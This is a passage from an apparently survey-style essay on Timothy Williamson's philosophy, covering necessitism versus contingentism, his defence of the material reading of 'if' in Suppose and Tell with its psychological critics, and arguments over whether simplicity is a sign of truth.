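Contingentists who accept the being constraint can say that line 1 is a logical truth but not a necessary one, because Ted would not have been identical to anything if he had never existed. They then have to restrict the rule of necessitation, which blocks line 3. In a seminar handout, *Williamson's Modal Logic as Metaphysics*, Sider describes a further problem. If there had been no Ted, it seems that Ted would have had the property of being identical to nothing. By the being constraint, he would then have been something. Contingentists can answer that "It is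 not the case that Ted is something" doesn't attribute a property to Ted, whereas "Ted is such that he is not something" does. But we normally treat these sentences as equivalent, so contingentists need special rules to distinguish them. Williamson considers this evidence that contingentism "goes against the logical grain", but not a refutation.

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior restricted necessitation more drastically. He thought that without Ted there would have been no propositions about Ted, and so no truths about him. Even "if Ted is human, then Ted is human" is therefore not necessary in Prior's system, only "weakly necessary", meaning that it couldn't have been false. Williamson objects that Prior can't properly express contingentism. In Prior's system, "possibly, there is no such thing as Ted" isn't true. "It is not necessary that Ted is something" is true, but so is "it is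 not necessary that if Ted is human, then Ted is human", so neither sentence can be used to say that there might have been no Ted.

In 1963, Kripke found another way to block the proof. He allowed only sentences without names or unbound variables as theorems, which rules out the proof's first step. "Everything is identical to something" is still a necessary truth, but it means only that whatever there might have been would have been something. The drawback is that we can no longer use the logic to reason about Ted by name.

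None of these changes seems to have serious drawbacks. Free logic even looks like a reasonable correction, since we use names like "Pegasus" that don't name anything. If this were the whole case for necessitism, most philosophers could reasonably prefer a slightly more complicated logic to such a strange theory.

### Generalising about properties

Williamson relies more on second-order logic, which lets us generalise about predicates as well as names. From "Ana is tall" we can infer that someone is tall and also, roughly, that Ana has some property. Williamson warns that the word "property" suggests a special kind of thing, which isn't quite what he means, but the idea is hard to explain in English without it. Mathematicians need such generalisations to state the principle of induction in full. According to this principle, if zero has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number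 does too, then every number has it.

The principle of induction is of little use unless we know which properties there are. Williamson holds that for any condition, there is a property that necessarily belongs to exactly the things that meet it. He also thinks this is a necessary truth. Applied to the condition of being Ted, it implies that there would have been a property that could belong only to Ted even if he had never existed. Williamson asks of his own case, "how can it lock onto me in my absence?", and he thinks contingentists can't explain this.

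Contingentists could adopt a weaker principle, on which the property only has to belong to the right things as they actually are. If we combine being brown with being a cow, this principle gives us a property that belongs to all the brown cows and nothing else. But it doesn't guarantee that the same property would have belonged to the right animals if some of those cows had been white. Williamson argues that every weakening contingentists could accept makes second-order logic too weak for mathematics. Sider doesn't see how to find a better weakening, and grants that necessitists have the simpler and stronger logic.

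One can also accept Williamson's principle about properties but remain a contingentist about people and other individuals. "In Defence of Hybrid Contingentism", a 2022 article by Lukas Skiba, defends this combination. In his interview with Gricius, Williamson calls the contrast between the two levels "ugly and implausible". This objection is weak, because individuals and properties are different enough that one might be contingent and the other not. The main difficulty is explaining how there could be a property of being Ted without Ted.

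Williamson also argues that contingentists can't take possible-worlds semantics at face value. They want to say that there could have been things that there aren't, but any model they build has to use actual things to represent them. *Modal Logic and Contingentism (2016)* replies that contingentists can accept the semantics as fully as necessitists can.

### Whether you might never have existed

The obvious objection to necessitism is that your parents might never have met, in which case you wouldn't have existed. Williamson answers that you could not have failed to be something, although you might not have been concrete (roughly, located in space and time). He agrees that there would have been no such person as you. If that is all people mean when they say you might not have existed, they are right, and necessitism is consistent with what they say.

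The same distinction helps with a famous joke of Quine's. He asked whether the possible fat man in the doorway is the same as the possible bald man in the doorway, and how many possible men are standing there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Bernard Linsky and Edward Zalta, explains that a merely possible man in the doorway is something that could have been a man in the doorway but is neither a man nor in the doorway. So no merely possible men are standing there.

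Williamson's necessitism does more than replace the word "existing" with "concrete", because it lets necessitists derive the complications of free logic from a simple logic, whereas contingentists have to build them in. When necessitists talk only about concrete things, they need an extra premise to generalise, as contingentists do. If Ted is famous, it follows that some concrete thing is famous only if Ted is concrete. This requires no special rule, because we likewise need the premise that Rex is a dog to infer from "Rex barks" that some dog barks. Necessitists still have to say which things could have been concrete together, which is no easier than saying which things could have existed together, as contingentists must.

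This doesn't explain why people who understand the distinction still find it obvious that nothing at all would have been you. Williamson has to say that they are wrong. In an interview with Liu, Wen and Ren (2026), in *Foundations and Extensions of Logic*, he says that no judgement we start with is completely immune to revision. For example, if someone whirls an object round and lets go, people expect it to carry on in a circle, but we know from physics that it won't. The comparison helps him only a little. We can watch the object fly off in a straight line, but nobody can observe a merely possible person, so the theory itself is our only reason to change our minds about you.

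It is hard to say how much weight the verdict deserves, because most people rarely think about absolutely everything and may have no firm opinion on whether there would have been a non-concrete thing that could have been you. Bricker (2014), in *Methodology of Modal Logic as Metaphysics*, suggests that Williamson may respect common opinion well enough as long as he doesn't add a huge number of concrete objects, as David Lewis did by holding that other possible worlds are as real and concrete as ours.

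### Sider's objection

Sider accepts Williamson's general method but doubts that simplicity and strength count for much in modal logic. He points out that we don't expect simple laws about everything we have a word for. If someone proposed that all false statements are lies, we wouldn't take the proposal seriously just because it is simple. We would say that people sometimes make honest mistakes.

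Sider's other example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called something "grue" if it is green and we examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and we don't. If we had as much reason to believe simple laws about grue things as simple laws about green things, simplicity would not help us predict the colour of the next emerald.

Sider thinks we should ultimately expect simplicity only in terms of certain basic concepts, such as those of physics, mathematics and ordinary logic. Detectives may still prefer the single-murderer hypothesis, because they know murderers usually act alone and because several murderers would require a physically more complicated world. But Sider thinks necessity is more like grue. On his view, a truth is necessary if it belongs to one of several kinds on a list, such as mathematical truths, and convention partly determines which kinds are on the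 list. If so, there is no reason to expect simple laws about necessity.

This is more careful than what Sider wrote in 2013. Baron (2018), in *Do not revise Ockhams Razor without*, quotes him as saying that the preference for simplicity "should be restricted to theories about the fundamental nature of the world". Thunder finds no good reason to accept a related proposal, that we should avoid multiplying fundamental entities but need not avoid multiplying others.

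Sider could be wrong about necessity, and he admits that philosophers have struggled to reduce it to anything else. But he thinks a fundamental concept should also have a record of explaining things. Metaphysicians have used necessity a great deal, but metaphysics is speculative. Possible worlds have been very useful to linguists, but Sider suspects that any suitable set of alternatives would have served them as well. He finds this reply a little uncomfortable, because people who want to do physics without believing in numbers say much the same about mathematics.

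### Abduction outside fundamental physics

Williamson replies that investigators rely on simplicity in chemistry, archaeology and criminology, and that these fields' connection with physics is too loose to explain why. We can't define "gang killing" in the language of physics except by an endless list of physical situations with nothing distinctive in common. If a concept with such a messy definition were unfit for abduction, detectives couldn't use it either.

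This is a good objection to Sider's account of detectives, but it doesn't help necessitism much. A detective wants to know who committed one murder, not to find a law that holds for all possible murders. Williamson himself asks why we should expect simple laws without exceptions in non-fundamental terms. Biologists usually settle for models, like the one of foxes and rabbits. If necessity is like the concepts of biology, the simplicity of necessitism may be a reason to use it as a model, but not to believe it is true of absolutely everything.

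Williamson has a better argument from physics. Physicists often describe a system by its phase space, the set of all its possible states. For *n* particles, this space typically has 6*n* dimensions, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum. The system passes through only some of these states, but the theory covers them all. Suppose physicists propose that if the system is in state A, it will be in state B a second later, and they know that by accident it is never in A. "Whenever the system is in A, it is in B a second later" is then trivially true, but this doesn't confirm their theory. They are making a claim about what would have to happen if the system were in A, so physics is partly about necessity and possibility.

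It follows that Sider should let simplicity count when we theorise about what is physically possible. The contingentists' most convincing examples, such as that Wittgenstein could have had a child, are about physical possibility. If simplicity supports necessitism about physical possibility, contingentists lose those examples. They could still say that different things might have existed under different laws of nature, but few people became contingentists for that reason.

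But physics doesn't provide the rest of the argument. Physicists who study a system of *n* particles keep the number fixed because they have chosen to study that system, not because they have discovered that there couldn't have been other particles. Similarly, biologists let the number of foxes change without deciding whether an unborn fox is already something. To support necessitism about physical possibility, Williamson still needs the proof about Ted and the principle about properties.

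Sider and Williamson also disagree about how to weigh a simpler logic against having to posit more things. If there are finitely many subatomic particles, there could have been another one, and another after that. Williamson is therefore committed to infinitely many things that could have been particles, with nothing to tell them apart. In his book, he says that logic has been far more successful than ontology, the study of what there is, so we shouldn't complicate our logic to avoid positing more things. Sider answers that logic as a whole has an excellent record, but modal logic has had most of its successes within philosophy. He adds that ontology also has an excellent record if we include discoveries such as electrons and black holes.

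Williamson points out that modal logic has many uses outside philosophy, but these mostly concern knowledge, time or the running of programs. Philosophers agree on much of the logic of necessity, including that whatever is necessary is true, but they don't agree on whether everything is necessarily something. Modal logic's track record therefore supports the part that contingentists already accept. Someone who thinks that necessity is a mixed and partly conventional category can reasonably remain a contingentist, but should explain why physicists can reason so systematically about possible states.

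## Worked comparison: what "if" means

Williamson's theory of "if" conflicts with judgements that people make every day, whereas necessitism conflicts with one that most people rarely make. He defends the theory in *Suppose and Tell* (2020), a book about conditionals, which are sentences of the form "if A, C". The dispute over which conditionals are true goes back at least to the third century BCE, when the poet Callimachus, whom Williamson quotes, wrote that even the crows on the rooftops were cawing about it.

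On the material reading, which Williamson accepts, "if A, C" is false when A is true and C is false, and true in every other case. It is therefore equivalent to "either not A, or C". Logicians call "if", understood in this way, the material conditional. When A is false, the whole sentence is true, whatever C is. This has some strange results:

- "If Mary's ticket wins the lottery, it will lose" is true as long as her ticket doesn't win.
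- "If my roof is collapsing, my possessions will all be unharmed", an example from Nolan (2022), in *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro*, is true as long as the roof isn't collapsing.

Both sentences sound plainly false, and examples like these have led most philosophers and linguists to give up the material reading. Rothschild (2021), in *Living in a Material World*, says that the brightest philosophers volunteer to defend "seemingly hopeless causes" like this one.

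### Why anyone would accept the material reading

Suppose a detective knows only that either the butler or the gardener did it. The detective can assume that the butler didn't do it, infer that the gardener did, and conclude that if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did. So the "or" sentence is enough to establish the "if" sentence. The reverse also holds, because anyone who accepts "if A, C" and A can infer C. The "if" sentence therefore rules out the possibility that neither of them did it, which is all the "or" sentence rules out. The two sentences are equivalent, as the material reading implies.

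The detective used two rules. One lets us infer "if A, C" after deriving C from the supposition A, and the other lets us infer C from "if A, C" and A. Mathematicians use both rules constantly, and nobody has to teach them a special mathematical meaning of "if".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* nicknames the supporters of the three main theories Hook, Arrow and Supp. Hook accepts the material reading, whose usual symbol is ⊃. Arrow thinks conditionals are true or false, but that their truth depends on more than whether A and C are true. In 1968, for example, Robert Stalnaker proposed that "if A, C" is true when C is true in the possible world most like ours in which A is true. Supp thinks that to assert "if A, C" is to assert C on the supposition that A. Dorothy Edgington, who defends a view of this kind, holds that a conditional has no truth value when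 A is false.

### Supposing A and judging C

Williamson thinks that we mainly assess "if A, C" by supposing A, assessing C on that supposition, and taking the same attitude to the whole sentence. He calls this the suppositional heuristic. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described something very similar in a 1929 footnote.

Suppose Mary has a ticket in a lottery with a prize of a million pounds. We accept "If Mary's ticket wins, she will get lots of money" because, once we suppose that her ticket wins, we accept that she will get lots of money. We reject "If Mary's ticket wins, it will lose" for a similar reason. If we don't know how she likes to spend money, we suspend judgement on "If Mary's ticket wins, she will buy a new house".

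The heuristic is useful because it lets us judge a conditional without knowing whether A is true. We can tell that if John drops the vase, it will smash, just by imagining him dropping it, even if we have no idea how likely that is.

We can also use the heuristic to estimate probabilities. For example, we can apply it to "If the number is even, it is six", said of a roll of a fair die. If we suppose that the number is even, it must be 2, 4 or 6, so the heuristic gives the sentence a probability of 1/3. On the material reading, the sentence is false if the number is 2 or 4 and true if it is 1, 3, 5 or 6, so its probability is 2/3.

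The difference between the two figures is always the probability that A is false, multiplied by the probability that C is false if we suppose A. Here, that is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The difference can't be negative, so if the material reading is right, the heuristic never gives too high a probability, but it can give one that is much too low.

### Lewis's triviality result

Since 1/3 seems the right answer, it is natural to look for a meaning of "if" that makes it right. In 1976 David Lewis proved that no such meaning exists, provided that the sentence says the same thing whatever the person assessing it knows. We can see the problem by applying the heuristic to the die several times:

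1. If you learn that the number is six, then on the supposition that it is even, it is certainly six. So the conditional has a probability of 1.
2. If you learn that the number isn't six, then on the supposition that it is even, it certainly isn't six. So the conditional has a probability of 0.
3. You haven't learned either of these things yet. The chance of a six is 1/6, so the conditional's probability should now be (1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 0) = 1/6.
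4. But when you apply the heuristic directly, you get 1/3.

By the same reasoning, "if A, C" would always have to be exactly as probable as C alone, so supposing A could never make C more or less likely. Philosophers call this a triviality result because the heuristic could give consistent probabilities only in trivial situations with no more than two possible outcomes, unlike the roll of a die, which has six.

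Williamson also has a proof that doesn't use probabilities. He takes as a premise that Mary's ticket loses, then supposes that it wins. The premise and the supposition contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. It follows that she gets rich, so by the heuristic we should accept "If Mary's ticket wins, she gets rich". It also follows that she doesn't get rich, so we should reject the same sentence. Mathematicians often suppose contradictory things, but this never causes trouble, because when they refute C on the supposition A, they write "if A, not C" and don't reject "if A, C".

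In *Suppositional Attitudes and the Reliability of Heuristics for Assessing Conditionals*, Salerno replies that the inconsistency probably comes from Williamson's assumptions about what it is to reject something on a supposition, and that another natural account of rejection avoids it. This reply is promising for the proof about Mary, since we could refuse to reject anything on a supposition that contradicts our premises. It is harder to see how it would help with the die, where nobody has to suppose anything contradictory.

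If the heuristic is inconsistent, no meaning of "if" can make all its results correct, and every theory will face apparent counterexamples. The absurd sound of "If Mary's ticket wins, it will lose" is therefore not enough to refute the material reading. But this doesn't show that the material reading is better than its rivals, which may face fewer or less serious apparent counterexamples.

### Williamson's abductive case

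Williamson's main positive argument is that the material reading is the most informative one on which the heuristic never makes us too confident. Suppose someone peeks at the die and truthfully tells you that the number is 3 or 6. You can then be certain that if it is even, it is 6. If the number is actually 3, you will be certain of something untrue unless the conditional is true in that case. The same goes for 1 and 5. So the conditional has to be true for 1, 3, 5 and 6, as it is on the material reading. We could also make it true for 2 or 4, but it would then be less informative, with no benefit.

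He also argues from testimony, using a story adapted from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. In a nuclear power plant, one detector controls several warning lights. When the detector is working, every light is red if the core is overheating and green if it isn't. When the detector is broken, each light is red or green at random. An engineer called East sees only one light, which is red, and reports, "If the detector is working, the core is overheating." Another engineer, West, sees only one light, which is green, and reports, "If the detector is working, the core is not overheating." A controller who trusts both engineers but doesn't know what either saw concludes that the detector isn't working.

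This conclusion follows immediately on the material reading, but on Stalnaker's original theory the two reports contradict each other. The controller couldn't have accepted both by using the suppositional heuristic, so Williamson thinks we have a second heuristic of accepting conditionals from people we trust, just as we accept their other statements. The title *Suppose and Tell* refers to the two heuristics.

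Williamson's theory also unifies two kinds of conditional. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is probably false. Many philosophers have concluded that "if" works differently in the two sentences. Williamson thinks "if" means the same in both and the difference comes from "would". It makes the second sentence about a range of possible worlds, not just the actual one.

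So Williamson offers the simplest available meaning for "if", together with heuristics that he thinks we have good reason to believe in anyway. He compares this with theories that complicate the meaning to match more of our verdicts, and *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* lists work on conditionals among the places where philosophers overfit. His theory does fairly well on his own four-part test for blaming a heuristic. He identifies the heuristic, cites experiments in which people seem to use it, and shows how it produces the verdicts he rejects. The fourth part is to explain why "if" should still have the material meaning, and for this he relies on arguments like the one about 3 and 6.

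Nolan questions whether the heuristic is independent of our prior judgements about conditionals. He agrees that supposing and conditionals are closely linked, but suggests that we may rely on conditionals when we suppose, rather than the reverse. If someone supposes that London Zoo acquires a woolly mammoth, it doesn't follow on that supposition that the zoo also acquires a velociraptor. Perhaps we see this because we already reject the conditional "If the zoo acquires a mammoth, it acquires a velociraptor". If so, supposing doesn't explain why we make the judgements about conditionals that Williamson considers mistaken. The vase example somewhat favours Williamson, because we seem able to imagine the vase falling and smashing without a prior opinion about a conditional. But Nolan could answer that an unconscious opinion guides our imagination.

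### The evidence from psychology

The most detailed reply is by van Rooij, Krzyżanowska and Douven (2023), in *Williamson's Abductive Case for the Material Conditional Account*. They argue that Williamson has some of the data wrong, and that even if he were right, other theories would explain the data at least as well.

Van Rooij and colleagues begin with the conditional "If Alice gets lost in Death Valley in July, the heat won't kill her." Very few people die of heat, so on the material reading this is almost certainly true. The heuristic gives it a probability close to zero. They say that a procedure that makes errors this large, always in the same direction, is a bias and not a reliable heuristic. Worse, if the material reading is correct, we need this bias, since someone who gave the sentence its supposedly correct probability might encourage Alice to go.

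Williamson answers that being too cautious about conditionals usually does less harm than being too trusting. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If the heuristic gives a conditional a probability of 95 per cent, the material conditional's probability can't be more than 5 points higher. So the heuristic is reliable when it leads us to accept a conditional, and its large errors occur when it leads us to reject one. He can also say that the heuristic gives Alice's friends the number they need, the probability that she survives if she gets lost. But this makes the material conditional's own probability look rather useless, since nobody planning a trip would want to know it.

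Betting raises a similar problem. In experiments by Guy Politzer and colleagues, the price people considered fair for a bet on a conditional matched the heuristic. So they would pay about 33 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the sentence about the die is true. If the material reading is right, the sentence is true two times out of three, so anyone who sells the bet at that price loses about 33 cents on average. Most people would surely expect to call off the bet if the number is odd, and on those terms 33 cents is fair. This suggests they don't think an odd number makes the sentence true.

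Some of the experiments also count against the heuristic itself. Most psychologists had tested ordinary conditionals, in which A makes C more likely. When Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues included realistic conditionals in which A doesn't make C more likely, the probabilities people gave were no longer close to those the heuristic predicts.

Peter Collins and colleagues studied what people learn from being told a conditional. In one example, either a professor of medicine or a medical student says, "If a patient on this ward has malaria, then they'll make a good recovery." Participants became more confident that a patient would recover given that the patient had malaria, especially when the speaker was an expert. But participants with no strong opinions beforehand didn't change their separate estimates of how likely a patient was to have malaria and how likely a patient was to recover.

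On the material reading, both estimates should have changed. Someone might start at 50 per cent for each and see no connection between them. Learning that either the patient doesn't have malaria or the patient will recover should then lower their estimate for malaria to 33 per cent and raise their estimate for recovery to 67 per cent. Van Rooij and colleagues think that Williamson could explain the missing changes only with a separate, ad hoc explanation for each. He might suggest that people took the speaker's mention of malaria as a sign that it was more common than they had thought. When malaria and recovery both seemed very unlikely at first, hearing the conditional did raise both estimates. This effect could cancel out a fall in the estimate for malaria, but not a rise in the estimate for recovery. The experiment is good evidence against Williamson's theory, because he argues that people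 use conditionals to pass on exactly the information that the material reading assigns to them.

The same critics doubt that a real controller would believe both engineers. In another experiment, participants trusted a specialist nurse less after the nurse recommended Valium for a severe cough. The controller might likewise decide that one engineer had made a mistake. Krzyżanowska and Douven (2023), in *Williamson on conditionals and testimony*, argue that such stories support neither the material reading nor the claim that testimony can override the suppositional heuristic. The nurse experiment is weak evidence about the controller, since it didn't involve conditionals. Whether or not most people would infer that the detector is broken, the inference seems reasonable, and a theory of "if" should explain why.

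### Three rivals

Van Rooij and colleagues describe three theories that can explain this without the material reading. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti suggested the simplest, on which "if A, C" is neither true nor false when A is false. The sentence about the die is then true if the number is 6, false if it is 2 or 4, and neither if it is odd. To find its probability, we consider only the cases where it is true or false, and get 1/3. Lewis's argument fails because step 3 gives weight to the odd numbers. If we count only the even ones, the average is (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 0), which is also 1/3. The theory also accounts for the engineers' reports, since one of them is false unless the detector is broken.

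But de Finetti's theory requires changes to logic. It counts a conditional as true only when both parts are true. By the usual standard of validity, on which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, "If the butler didn't do it, the gardener did" would therefore entail "The butler didn't do it, and the gardener did". Van Rooij and colleagues therefore use a different definition of validity and a special way of joining conditionals with "and".

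On the second theory, what a conditional says depends on what the speaker knows. Your sentence about the die would then say something different after you learn that it shows 3 or 6, and Williamson's argument from that example would fail. But the controller understands the engineers without knowing what they saw, which is a difficulty for this theory. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that we often learn something from a sentence without knowing its context. Someone who overhears "He then took a knife and murdered her" learns a good deal without knowing who the people are.

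Krzyżanowska and Douven helped develop the third theory, inferentialism. It holds that "if A, C" is true when there is a compelling argument from A and background assumptions to C, and the argument wouldn't be compelling without A. This explains why conditionals sound odd when A has nothing to do with C. In two experiments, people's ratings of how strongly C followed from A predicted the probabilities they gave to conditionals better than the suppositional heuristic did, even for ordinary conditionals.

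Inferentialism also has drawbacks. A compelling argument can have true premises and a false conclusion, so under inferentialism "if A, C" and A don't guarantee C. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that C will nearly always be true in such cases, which is enough to explain why we rely on the inference. The theory also needs extra definitions for "even if" and for sentences like "If hell freezes over, Emma will not marry Jim", and nobody had tested these definitions when the paper appeared. Williamson would see them as similar to the clauses that philosophers kept adding to the definition of knowledge. It also isn't obvious how inferentialists get 1/3 for the die, since everyone knows there is no compelling argument from "it is even" to "it is six".

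Van Rooij and colleagues don't choose between the three theories, and don't have to, because an abductive argument fails if even one rival does as well. De Finetti's theory is the most serious competitor because it is nearly as simple as the material reading and agrees with many more of our verdicts. Williamson can object that its logic of conditionals isn't classical, but how much this matters depends on how well that logic works in mathematics and science.

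### Whether a theory of meaning must explain how people speak

Willer, in a review of *Suppose and Tell*, objects that semanticists want to explain what it is to understand a language, including how speakers judge sentences true or false and draw inferences from them. A theory can't help with this if it regularly predicts the opposite of what speakers do. Willer's best example involves negation. "It is not the case that if Mary called heads, she won" seems to mean the same as "If Mary called heads, she didn't win". Hardly anyone would infer from the first sentence that Mary called heads, but on the material reading this follows, because a material conditional is false only when its antecedent is true.

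Williamson answers that the meaning and the heuristics together explain how people speak. Nolan rejects the material reading but accepts that this combination may predict quite well which conditionals people accept and reject. Williamson also points out that we rarely negate a whole conditional. We would sooner say "If he drops the vase, it won't break" than "It is not the case that if he drops the vase ...", which is clumsy and hard to assess. And he thinks a large gap between theory and observation is typical of developed sciences.

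Willer replies that Williamson's theory of meaning underfits the data, and that Williamson has to extend the heuristic with separate, specially designed procedures for more complicated conditionals. This is a fair complaint, because a comparison of simplicity should count those procedures too. The appeal to other sciences also needs more support. A ball rolling across a carpet soon stops, although according to Newton's first law it would keep rolling for ever if nothing acted on it. Physicists blame friction, and they can test this with smoother surfaces, on which the ball rolls further. To defend the material reading in the same way, Williamson needs situations in which the suppositional heuristic has less influence and people treat "if" more like the material conditional. Mathematical proof fits this pattern reasonably well. Testimony should too, but the participants who heard about malaria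 didn't respond as the material reading predicts.

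## Whether theoretical virtues are signs of truth

Classical logic, necessitism and the material reading of "if" are simple, strong theories, and Williamson treats this as a reason to believe them. His opponents can agree that they are simple and strong but still ask why that would make them more likely to be true. Philosophers have three main answers. Simple theories might be more probable before we look at the evidence, they might get more support from evidence that fits them, or they might predict new cases better.

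### Three defences

A theory's prior probability is how probable it is before we consider the evidence. Huemer describes two arguments for giving simple theories higher priors. One is that there is a limit to how simple a theory can be, but no limit to how complicated. The probabilities of all the levels of complexity have to add up to 1, so they must eventually shrink towards zero, as in the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. The probabilities could still peak at, say, the third level, but we would then want to know what was special about that level.

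The other argument is that there are more complicated theories than simple ones. Suppose the truth is as likely to be simple as complicated, and there are three simple theories and five complicated ones. Then each simple theory has a probability of 1/6, and each complicated one has a probability of 1/10. This argument doesn't assume that the world is probably simple, so it avoids the objection, made by the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, that we can't know in advance that the world contains few things.

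Neither argument supports strength, since a theory can't be more probable than a weaker theory it entails. The second defence does better here because it is about likelihood, the probability a theory gives to the evidence. If your lamp and computer go off at the same moment, there might have been a power cut, or the bulb might have burnt out just as the computer crashed. The power cut is the better explanation because it would turn both off at once, whereas two separate breakdowns could have happened hours apart.

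Now suppose you left the light and the computer on, went away for six months and came home to find them both off. A power cut is still the simpler explanation, but it would have to be happening just as you got back, whereas the bulb and the computer could easily both have failed in six months. Huemer concludes that simplicity mattered in the first case only because the simpler hypothesis made a riskier prediction, which came true.

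Dellsén uses similar reasoning to support theories that explain several kinds of fact. Darwin's theory explains why separate regions have different animals, and also why a human hand is built like a bat's wing. The theory that God made different species for different regions explains only the first. The regional differences give us no reason to expect the similarity between hands and wings, so that similarity is much more probable on Darwin's theory. Van Fraassen would reply, correctly, that the laws of probability don't oblige anyone to assign probabilities in this way, but they alone don't oblige anyone to expect the sun to rise either.

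Williamson relies on the defence from prediction when he cites Akaike's work on overfitting. Scientific practice gives this defence a lot of support, within limits. Dubova and colleagues point out that very complex models have recently predicted protein folding and the climate well. *Simplicity and the Sub-family Problem for Model Selection* adds that criteria like Akaike's are reliable only if there was a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each model. Philosophers often fail to meet this condition because they design theories to fit cases that everyone already knows.

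### Ten verdicts

To illustrate the defence from likelihood with numbers, suppose people give a yes-or-no verdict on each of ten cases. Their verdicts are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. A rigid theory of knowledge fixes the right answer in all ten cases. A fully flexible theory has a separate clause for each case, which its defender can set either way. The flexible theory gives us no reason to expect any one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts more than another, so each has a probability of 1/1,024 on that theory.

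Suppose that the verdict on the seventh case goes against the rigid theory and the other nine verdicts agree with it. The rigid theory gives this pattern a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, which is about 40 times the 1/1,024 that the flexible theory gives it. If we thought the two theories equally probable beforehand, we should now think the rigid one about 40 times as probable as the flexible one, even though it conflicts with a verdict that the flexible one can accommodate.

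The flexible theory's defender might object that we should first set its clauses to match the verdicts. The resulting theory gives the pattern a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, nine times the probability the rigid theory gives it. But this is only one of 1,024 possible settings. If they share the flexible theory's prior probability equally, the rigid theory is still about 114 times as probable as this one. Huemer makes the same point about curves. Choosing exact values for the adjustable parts of a model raises its likelihood but lowers its prior probability.

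The size of the lead depends on how often verdicts are wrong. This table gives the odds for the rigid theory against the original flexible one, assuming that they started equal:

| Verdicts against the rigid theory | 1% wrong | 10% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 926 to 1 | 357 to 1 | 29 to 1 |
| One | 9 to 1 | 40 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Two | 1 to 11 | 4 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Three | 1 to 1,048 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 |

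The odds of 40 to 1 for the rigid theory assume that 10 per cent of verdicts are wrong, which is the rate that favours it most when one verdict goes against it. If the rate is 50 per cent, or as low as 0.1 per cent, the lead disappears, so someone who doesn't know the rate can't claim those odds. Choosing the rate after seeing the verdicts would be cheating, because it makes the error rate one more adjustable part of the theory. With three verdicts against the rigid theory, for example, its defender could turn odds of 1 to 2 into 2 to 1 by setting the rate at 30 per cent. Treating every rate up to 50 per cent as equally likely gives odds of about 18 to 1 in the case with one contrary verdict, but this is also an assumption about the rate. Philosophers need to measure how often verdicts are wrong, as Weinberg recommends.

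Shared errors do even more damage. Suppose all ten verdicts come from one heuristic, which is right about either every case or none. Each verdict still has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, but no verdict can be wrong alone. The rigid theory now gives the pattern a probability of zero, so a single conflicting verdict refutes it.

A heuristic can also make a false theory look good, as it does with the principle that one grain never matters to a heap. If people would give the same ten verdicts whether or not the rigid theory was true, the verdicts support neither theory. McIntyre's claim that philosophers' errors are mostly bias therefore threatens the defence from likelihood as well as the one from prediction.

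### Huemer and Bradley on physicalism

Huemer's argument against parsimony in philosophy starts from the claim that philosophers, unlike scientists, have no record of successful predictions. Philosophers could rely on the scientists' record only if they knew why simplicity works in science, so that they could check whether the same reason applies in philosophy.

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier posited a new planet, Neptune, to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He could adjust two things, the planet's mass and its orbit. If he had posited 83 planets, he could have adjusted 166 things and fitted almost any observations. His theory is also one of an endless series of theories that posit one planet, two planets, three planets, and so on.

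Huemer thinks the dispute between physicalism and dualism is different. Physicalists and dualists agree that there are minds and brains but disagree about how they are related. Counting theories doesn't favour physicalism. Three theories posit a single kind of thing: physicalism, idealism (everything is mental) and neutral monism (everything is at bottom neither mental nor physical). Only dualism posits two. Physicalism is also no more rigid than dualism. Whatever correlations scientists find between mental states and brain states, dualists can posit laws connecting them, and physicalists can say that the mental states depend on the brain states.

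The philosopher Darren Bradley replied in 2018 that Huemer had counted only the theories philosophers now take seriously, whereas prior probabilities should cover every theory we can't rule out in advance. If there are four possible kinds of substance, four theories posit just one kind and six posit two. If each group gets half the probability, each one-kind theory has 1/8 and each two-kind theory has 1/12.

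This argument isn't very convincing, because it is hard to see why each group should get half. Bradley's argument from likelihood is better. Physicalism implies that whatever happens in the brain has physical causes, if it has any. Dualism allows for decisions that move our bodies without a physical cause. So if scientists keep finding physical causes and never seem to need any other kind, this supports physicalism. Huemer had already objected that physicalists could always posit an undiscovered physical cause, and that nobody can yet explain everything the brain does. But Bradley only needs to claim that we are more likely to keep finding physical causes if physicalism is true, which is hard to deny. The evidence doesn't count against dualists who think that mental states have no physical effects.

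Bradley admits that the two sides in a philosophical dispute often expect the same evidence, in which case likelihood can't favor either side. Necessitists and contingentists, for example, expect to observe exactly the same things, so necessitists have to rely on prior probability or on data of another kind, such as the success of a logic.

### Lange on coincidences

Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, objects that Huemer considers only theories about what there is. Philosophers also try to state the rules behind our practices, such as how we judge whether someone knows something or has explained something. Lange thinks simplicity can matter in stating these rules for the same reasons as in science.

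His main example is Quine's attack on the idea of analytic truths, which are supposed to be true by virtue of their meaning, like "All bachelors are unmarried". If someone keeps asking for your reasons, you can properly stop at a basic truth of this kind. Quine noticed that you can also stop at "There have been black dogs". Carnap explained these two stopping points separately, the first by the conventions of our language and the second by experience. Quine explained both by their central place in our whole system of beliefs.

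On Carnap's view, it is a coincidence that two unrelated sources give beliefs exactly the same status. Lange compares this to two students handing in identical papers, which is much more probable if they worked together than if they worked separately. In both cases, the simpler hypothesis has the higher likelihood.

The strength of this argument depends on how specific the similarity is. Lange gives it less weight when philosophers look for a single theory of scientific explanation. Many different things can help us understand the world, so it would be no great coincidence if there were several ways to explain something. By the same standard, simplicity should count only moderately in favour of a post-Gettier theory of knowledge that uses one condition to explain why Mary and everyone like her lack knowledge. Lacking knowledge, like failing a driving test, isn't a very specific similarity.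 People fail driving tests for many unrelated reasons, and nobody thinks that is a coincidence.

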